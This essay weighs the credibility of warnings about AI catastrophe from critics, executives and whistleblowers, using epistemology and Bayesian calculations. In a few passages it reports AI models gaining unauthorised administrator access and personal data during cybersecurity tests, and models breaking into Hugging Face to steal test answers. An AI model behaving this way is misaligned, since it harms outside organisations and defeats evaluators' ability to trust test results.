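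Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use Goldman's evidence in the way he hopes. Well-prepared debaters can outshine genuine experts who debate poorly. Scientists constantly rely on one another, and only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Levy thinks that in practice people who apply such tests extend the trust they already have. A listener who admires Hinton will count his alarm in Yudkowsky's favour, while one who admires LeCun may decide that Hinton has fallen for a bad argument. This seems to describe most disputes about AI accurately. But whether a prediction failed doesn't depend on whom the listener trusts, so track records are less open to the objection than Goldman's other evidence.

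### Stephen Hawking outside his field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts trespassers when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. This definition doesn't require a degree, so a self-taught person can be an expert.

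Stephen Hawking, a physicist who worked on black holes and the origin of the universe, looks like a clear case. In 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has no evidence that bears on the question. Hawking couldn't say this, since AI researchers know a great deal about how AI systems behave.
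- The trespasser's own field settles the matter. Physics settles part of it at most. In a newspaper article that year, Hawking and three co-authors pointed out that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. A physicist is entitled to say that such a machine is possible, but physics can't show what it would want.
- The trespasser's skills carry over. Ballantyne doubts that they often do. He cites Brazilian children who could do sums while selling snacks in the street but struggled with similar problems on paper at school. Hawking had no record of good judgment about AI to show that his skills had carried over.

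Hawking has a better defence in Ballantyne's advice that experts should never trespass alone. One of his co-authors on the article was Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Hawking also said only that AI "could" end the human race, and Ballantyne objects to confident answers, not to raising questions. On these grounds, Hawking's trespass was minor. His fame brought the warning a much larger audience. But if he was relying on Russell, he added very little evidence, so a listener who has already heard Russell should barely change their mind on hearing Hawking.

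Yudkowsky and Soares venture more boldly outside their expertise when they turn to international politics. They want nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on any country that develops superintelligence, a policy that Ball thinks could well start a nuclear war. He notes that they often admit they are not experts in what they are discussing but make huge, confident recommendations anyway. A listener could find them convincing about AI and still give their views on deterrence no special weight.

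### Experts on something nobody has built

Accusing someone of epistemic trespassing assumes that the field belongs to somebody else. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define a field's boundaries. For superintelligence, the answer isn't obvious. AI researchers can claim the field because they build the systems that might lead to superintelligence, and safety researchers can claim it because they have thought longest about how superintelligence could go wrong.

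Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields, such as what killed the dinosaurs. Whether AI will kill humanity is at least as mixed, since it involves machine learning, computer security, economics and international relations, and nobody is expert in all of these. By his standard, LeCun is trespassing when he says engineers will make AI safe in time, and so is Yudkowsky when he says they won't. Ballantyne would have both of them either acquire the missing expertise or become less confident. This advice is easier to follow for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% than for someone who puts it at 99.5% or below 1%.

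In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more tolerant of outsiders. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know whom to take seriously and when. A self-taught person can meet this condition, though it may be harder without colleagues.

Goldman distinguishes experts in the strong sense, who know many of the true answers to a field's main questions, from experts in the weak sense, who know the evidence, the arguments and what the field's leading people make of them. Perhaps nobody is yet an expert on superintelligence in the strong sense, since the main questions have no confirmed answers. Yudkowsky is certainly an expert in the weak sense, and he invented some of the arguments. Many AI professors are not, judging by a survey in which few AI experts were familiar with instrumental convergence. Listeners therefore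 have good reason to hear Yudkowsky out, but not to adopt his conclusion, because a person can know every argument in a debate and still be wrong.

### Argument and testimony

Rejecting an argument because of who made it is a fallacy. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, it makes no difference whether the author is a professor or left school at thirteen. Testimony is different because listeners have to take the speaker's word for it, so they are entitled to ask how reliable the speaker is. Goldman makes a similar distinction between believing a conclusion because one can see that the argument is good and believing it because the speaker seems to be the better expert.

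Most warnings about AI combine arguments that readers can judge for themselves with claims they have to take on trust. Yudkowsky's case depends partly on the idea that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI wouldn't automatically become kinder as it became smarter. Readers can think that through for themselves. His case also depends on the claim that AI companies can't reliably control what they build, and a layperson has to take someone's word for that.

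A listener who distrusts Yudkowsky can get a good part of his argument from his critics. The *Times* writer puts the chance of catastrophe at only 5% to 10%, but agrees that the companies don't really understand how their language models work or how to control them. Ball disliked the book but accepts that no one fully understands the models' reasoning. Even Truthdig's reviewer, who thinks Yudkowsky is dangerous and doubts that superintelligence is near, agrees that an uncontrolled one would probably kill everyone.

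Nobody can derive the 99.5% figure from the argument, so anyone who adopts it is relying on Yudkowsky's judgment, and his old forecasts are a fair reason to doubt it. He has become impatient with such figures himself, and told the *Times* that people should "stop making up these numbers".

Watkins' review is a poor answer to the book's argument, since Yudkowsky could be vain, long-winded and afraid of death and still be right about AI. It is a more reasonable answer to someone who believes in the danger only because Yudkowsky does. Even then, if he would have given the warning whether or not AI was dangerous, it isn't evidence either way. It would be evidence of safety only if he were more likely to give it when there was no danger, and none of his critics has shown that.

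## Executives who warn about their own products

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, sell the technology they warn about, which Yudkowsky does not. All three have said that AI might destroy humanity, and they keep building more powerful versions.

In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Less than a month later, the company ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. In a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, a comedian playing Amodei says that the heads of the AI companies "do not condone what we are doing", and the sketch ends with "I urge you to urge me to stop" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's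 IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

Such warnings have four common explanations. The executives may believe them, or they may be advertising how powerful their products are, asking for rules that would shut out rivals, or protecting themselves against later blame. An executive can have several of these motives at once, but each would lead to different behaviour.

### Sincere belief

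Musk, Altman and Amodei were all worried about AI before they had an AI product to sell. In 2014, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In February 2015, ten months before he and Musk helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. These warnings are hard to explain as marketing because they came before the products, though people who were sincere in 2015 may have other motives now.

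It is harder to see why someone who believes this would keep building AI. Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how companies build it. He argues that because several companies can build AI, a careful one near the front can reduce the total danger by showing rivals what is possible. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

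By this reasoning, a person can be frightened of AI and still build it. But every competitor can make the same argument, including one who only wants to get rich. The evaluation group METR found in a recent report, which Huamani cites, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

An executive who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should favor a coordinated stop. Amodei wants governments to slow development, but he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, because AI has great benefits and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He also thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. His position is therefore consistent, but it depends on the belief that companies can learn to build AI safely in time, and he has a large financial interest in that belief.

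Musk's actions are harder to reconcile with his warnings. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but he had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. These actions are also consistent with those of a competitor who needed time to catch up.

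Musk defended founding xAI by saying that he would pause AI if he could, but a pause wasn't realistic, so he would try to build a good version himself. He didn't break the pause letter's terms, since the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. In 2024 he also supported SB 1047, a California bill, opposed by OpenAI, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Founding xAI suggests that Musk never expected the pause to happen, but it is weak evidence about whether he fears AI.

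### Advertising

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* points out that such talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps them raise money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a $380 billion valuation, while Amodei was arguing that the responsible course was to build the most powerful AI before less careful competitors did.

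If the warnings are advertising, companies will probably make them when they have a product to launch, choose dangers that make it sound impressive, and stop when the warnings start to hurt sales.

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said it wouldn't release the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Instead, it published a version about a twelfth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. This "staged release" got GPT-2 far more press attention than a text generator would normally get. OpenAI was also about to start raising money. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

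The rest of the story is harder to explain as advertising. Spam is a mundane danger, and OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which an advertiser would have had little reason to publish. By then, two computer science graduates had released their own copy of the full model, so holding it back was achieving little. The next year, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it. This was both cautious and profitable, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the company's motives.

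Frightening people is also a strange way to sell them something. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters had a positive view of AI, and several chief executives told it privately that they feared a movement to ban the technology. If the warnings were meant to attract consumers, the executives should have stopped by now. Axios suggests they may be aimed at investors and large business customers, but Nvidia has attracted plenty of both while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, ridicules predictions of doom.

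### Rules that shut out rivals

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws closing liquor stores on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers wanted less competition. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI and cast chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would suffer from rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

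Executives who warn of catastrophe to shut out rivals should support rules that are expensive for small companies, and keep supporting them as they get closer to becoming law. Altman's record doesn't fit this well. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. By May 2025 he was telling senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a model's release. His change of position looks more like an ordinary company's dislike of regulation, which also casts doubt on the sincerity of his warnings.

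According to The AI Daily Brief, Anthropic did not sign an open letter in which nearly every other major technology company asked the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic charges for access to its models, so it would gain if the government restricted free ones. But a company that sincerely feared misuse would also hesitate to sign, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

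Amodei's proposed legislation would also restrict Anthropic. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and he would let the government block a model's release or even its training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would also leave US states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic would be giving up a lot for protection against start-ups, few of which can afford to train frontier models anyway.

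### Protection against blame

An executive who has warned of a disaster can later say that he told everyone. Companies selling shares have a particular reason to warn, because the law requires them to disclose risks to investors. If executives warn for these reasons, their companies should publish long, general lists of dangers in legal documents but make no expensive changes to what they do.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

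The length of a company's risk disclosure proves little. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, though it sells nothing that might cause human extinction. But the law doesn't explain why Anthropic warned about human extinction, which Mills says no company in modern history had done so starkly. Fear of shareholder lawsuits also can't explain Amodei's warnings in 2016, when he had no shareholders.

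### How much the warnings are worth

Sincere belief has the best support of the four explanations, at least for the early warnings, but the record doesn't rule out the others. A listener who hasn't settled on a single motive can still use the odds rule to decide how much weight to give a warning.

Suppose a sincere executive would warn with probability 0.7 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't, while a salesman would warn with probability 0.8 in either case. The listener doesn't know which of them is speaking, so the likelihood ratio is an average over both:

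ratio = (0.7s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (0.1s + 0.8(1 − s))

Here s is the probability that the executive is sincere. The last column of the table assumes a listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

| Chance that the executive is sincere | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 44% |
| 90% | 4.2 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 12% |

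If listeners see even a 10% chance that the executive is a salesman, the warning loses a good part of its value. At 50%, it is worth little more than a warning from the habitual warner described earlier. Even an entirely honest executive may be unable to do much about this, since a salesman would say the same thing.

An executive's warning loses less credibility if he gives it to avoid blame than if he gives it to advertise. People mostly protect themselves against things they think could happen, so an executive who warns to avoid blame probably sees some danger. Warnings in a prospectus are an exception, because lawyers have good reason to include a risk whether or not anybody believes in it.

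Listeners can learn more from details that a seller would rather leave out. According to Mills, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed the system's settings and accessed someone's personal information. This disclosure is much better evidence than Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because it describes something that happened and investors could sue if it were false.

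### What the public thinks the companies want

In Verasight's June 2026 survey, only 9% of Americans said that AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% said the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves. The other 48% chose neither. Verasight did not ask about warnings of catastrophe, although executives usually give such warnings and propose regulation in the same speech.

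CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults in May whether AI companies were encouraging people to use AI for each of four purposes. Of those surveyed, 78% said yes to increasing the companies' own power, 78% to replacing human workers, 71% to advancing science and medicine, and 68% to making tasks easier. The figures for power and science add up to 149%, so at least 49% must have said yes to both. Many people evidently think the companies have good aims as well as selfish ones. Republicans were a little more charitable than Democrats, but 75% of Republicans still said the companies wanted more power.

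People can distrust a company's motives and still accept its warnings. Someone who thinks AI companies are greedy for power may find it easier to believe that they will build something dangerous. In Engagious' focus groups, though, executives' warnings had little effect on conservatives.

### When words and deeds differ

Psychologists have studied a similar problem among climate scientists, whom critics often criticize for flying to conferences about carbon emissions. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber ran two large online experiments. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The experimenters randomly varied the description of the researcher's own energy use.

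Participants found researchers with large carbon footprints much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice, whether or not the participants considered climate change important. In a second paper, in 2019, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies a speaker recommended, though it harmed the speaker's credibility much less if the speaker had since cut their emissions.

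Messengers can also gain credibility by following their own advice. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign for rooftop solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than volunteers who hadn't. Keener volunteers might have recruited more people anyway, but in follow-up experiments participants took a volunteer's own panels as a sign that the volunteer believed in solar power.

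Admitting the contradiction seems to soften people's judgment. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues argue that people dislike hypocrites for falsely implying that they behave well. When the hypocrites in their experiments admitted doing what they condemned, participants no longer judged them harshly. Amodei does something similar when he describes the pull between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". The public's low opinion of AI companies suggests that such admissions have limited effect when the speaker is making billions. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, but Huamani notes that the pledge is voluntary, and 20% of Amodei's $22.7 billion fortune would still be about $4.5 billion.

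An executive's warning about superintelligence rests largely on his own judgment, so his behaviour is useful evidence of what he really thinks. His credibility therefore can't be judged in the same way as a climate scientist's. Other people can check the scientist's measurements, and how often he flies has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Economists call an act a costly signal if an insincere person would lose too much by imitating it. Anthropic had a chance to send one in late February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. The company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the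 Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

Anthropic sued. A district court largely sided with it in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

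The contract was a small loss for a company that had just raised $30 billion. The designation was a bigger threat because it could frighten off other customers. But Anthropic also gained from the dispute. According to *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to no. 1 on app stores*, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's store on 28 February. The company couldn't have counted on this gain when it refused, so the refusal is reasonable evidence that it would risk money for a principle.

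More Americans sided with Anthropic than with the government. The think tank ITIF commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, before the Pentagon made the designation official. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 47% considered penalising the company government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security. However, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many respondents were reacting to the pollster's description. In a March poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53% of likely voters said the government shouldn't be able to force AI companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations.

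Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March and named Hegseth in the question. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, but the parties were far apart:

| | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

In ITIF's survey, 39% of the Republicans who had heard of the dispute had called the penalty overreach. The two questions differ too much to measure a change, but Republicans may have been less sympathetic to Anthropic when the choice was between it and a member of Trump's cabinet. A company that makes a sacrifice can evidently win over some of its audience and alienate others.

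Sanchis argues that Anthropic's long-standing message about safety resonated only after its clashes with the government, when its actions matched its words. Her evidence is mainly a sharp rise in media coverage, which doesn't show that more people believed the message. None of these polls asked whether people had become more inclined to believe Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe, and the dispute was about weapons and surveillance. Trust in both Anthropic and Amodei was low that summer, but there are no earlier figures to show whether the dispute had raised it.

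### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei announced a step more directly about catastrophic risk. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

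The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on other improvements while they wait to train the new model.

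Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to achieve more. He estimates that if the company kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

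Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks. Others, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, were harsher. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing down to 50. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei used a similar comparison when he told CNBC that AI progress was like going from 60 miles per hour to being able to drive at 200, and that Anthropic might choose to speed up to 90 instead.

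These criticisms are about whether the delay makes anyone safer. How much it adds to Amodei's credibility depends on what it cost Anthropic, and a delay could be expensive without postponing danger by much. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If the company was still worth roughly what it had been on its first day of trading, the rise added more than $120 billion to its value. An executive who cared only about the share price might therefore have announced the same delay.

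The share price is an imperfect measure of the cost. Amodei couldn't be sure how investors would react, and rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price. The company could still lose customers if a competitor releases a better model while it waits.

Moving staff may be a stronger signal than the delay. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that critics who looked only at the delay had overlooked costly steps like this one. Outsiders can't easily check what the reassigned employees do each day, so they rely largely on what insiders tell them.

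## Employees who resign or blow the whistle

Present and former employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models know things that outsiders don't. They may have seen how a model behaved before its release, or how much computing power the safety researchers really got. An employee who quits to warn the public also gives up a salary and perhaps some friends, and no longer has to worry about promotion. In theory, this should make insiders unusually credible.

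Leaving a company, criticising it and revealing evidence of wrongdoing are different acts, though news reports often treat them as the same. Leaving shows only that the employee would rather be somewhere else. Criticism adds the employee's judgment, which listeners have to take on trust. Other people can check evidence, such as a document or a dated incident, so its value depends much less on who supplied it. Whistleblowing normally means revealing evidence, which AI insiders have done far less than leaving or criticising their companies.

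### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign an unusually harsh agreement. The reporter Kelsey Piper, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, had seen the agreement and said it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. TIME puts his equity at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

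He may not have lost the money. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours says only that he risked it, and after Piper's report OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected at the time to lose most of what he owned.

Kokotajlo revealed almost nothing about OpenAI's technology. The most damaging disclosure was about the exit agreement. Sam Altman apologised for the equity provision in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked company documents suggested he had known, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Readers could check his statement against the signed documents without trusting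 any former employee. The documents are good evidence about how candid OpenAI's leaders were, but not about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

The agreement also made former employees' silence misleading to outsiders. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, it prevented hundreds of them from criticising the company, and most other people didn't know about it. Anyone who noticed before May 2024 how few former employees complained might have concluded that they were content.

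In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov made this accusation in a declaration to a federal court, where lying is a crime, so it deserves more weight than a post on social media. But by then he was working for Anthropic, a competitor that benefits when OpenAI looks bad.

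Two watchdog groups collected material like this in "The OpenAI Files", which, according to Nolan (2025), draws on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. Collecting the claims makes them easier to check but adds no new witnesses.

### Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever

In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned within days of each other. The team was working out how people could control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, wrote in his farewell post that he was confident the company would make AGI "safe and beneficial". Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

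Someone counting alarmed exits would probably count both, even though one person criticised OpenAI and the other, Sutskever, spoke in its favour. His farewell is hard to take at face value, because he had initially supported the board's decision to fire Altman six months earlier, and OpenAI was still using its exit agreement. But nobody can tell from a polite farewell whether a person is being tactful or means it.

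Leike's complaint was more specific. OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Lawfare quotes him as saying that his researchers had been "struggling for compute". If that was false, OpenAI could have refuted it by publishing the figures. Instead, the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, which fits Leike's account of its priorities.

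Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Both kept working toward very capable AI. Leike's exit is better evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety than that building such AI will end in catastrophe, because joining a rival would have been a strange response if he had expected catastrophe.

OpenAI had fired another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a month before. By his account, he wrote a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him. OpenAI said he had leaked information. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, warns that Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later. Aschenbrenner didn't choose to leave, so losing his job isn't evidence of his sincerity,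 and being fired gave him a grievance. But if he describes the memo accurately, he raised his security concerns before he was fired.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. The risks they listed ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

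The signatories asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

They proposed these rules because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

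The letter asked for permission to disclose information but disclosed very little itself. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that Kokotajlo had made only one specific accusation in the accompanying *New York Times* article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Confidentiality agreements may explain why the signatories were so vague, but a listener can't treat undisclosed information as evidence, since a person with nothing to reveal could give the same excuse. Platformer expected readers to interpret the letter according to what they already believed about AI safety.

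OpenAI set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. Six of the 13 signatories had withheld their names, including four of the five who still worked at an AI company. Most of those current employees evidently thought that signing by name could harm them.

### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril". He is in some ways the ideal witness, because he knew the company's safety work well and wasn't joining a competitor. He planned to move back to Britain, write poetry and "become invisible", according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*.

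Having no motive to lie made him trustworthy, but that couldn't make up for a letter with little that a listener could use and nothing to check. He attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", so AI was only part of it, and he praised Anthropic at some length. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's four footnotes and closing poem. Lichtenberg reports that the letter reached about a million people in two days, compared with 6.1 million views for Leike's post.

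### The letter from more than 1,100 employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and there were more than 1,200 by the next.

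Many were very senior. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. Leike signed too, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints an estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed, using headcounts from LinkedIn:

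| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are a minimum for how many employees agreed, since some people had not seen the letter and others never sign anything.

Most signatories risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees were agreeing with their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman spoke the next day of a "need" to slow AI. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. That share is far below the four in five among current employees in 2024. The 2024 group was tiny, but the drop suggests that insiders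 had become less afraid to voice concern.

The letter's wording also limits what the signatures prove. Nate Soares criticised it for softening the danger, because he thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. Among the signatories, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping. The thousand signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow or stop AI development, but they did not agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

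The most alarming facts that summer came from companies rather than whistleblowers or departing employees. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. Listeners hardly need a whistleblower when the company responsible and its victim independently report the same break-in.

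### How surprising one exit is

A large company will probably have someone who quits in alarm whether or not there is any danger. Suppose that a company has 3,000 employees and that each has a 0.1% chance of a public, alarmed exit even if its AI is perfectly safe. Some people are anxious, some have read a frightening book, and some have fallen out with a manager and come to see the company in a darker light. The chance that at least one of them leaves in this way is:

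1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The three companies in the table above have about 26,000 employees between them. At the same rate, about 26 of them would quit and warn of disaster even if there were no danger, so a listener learns almost nothing from hearing that one has done so.

More alarmed exits are stronger evidence of danger. The next table is based on the assumptions that a real danger would raise each employee's chance of an alarmed exit to 0.5%, and that the listener initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real.

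| Alarmed exits | Chance with no danger | Chance with real danger | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| At least 5 | 18% | 99.9% | 5.4 | 38% |
| At least 10 | 0.1% | 93% | about 850 | 99% |

The 99% is much too high for any real company, because the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and a single event such as Altman's firing and return can push out a whole group. The two rates are also invented, and nobody has measured either. But the main result, that the first exit is weak evidence and the number of exits matters a great deal, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

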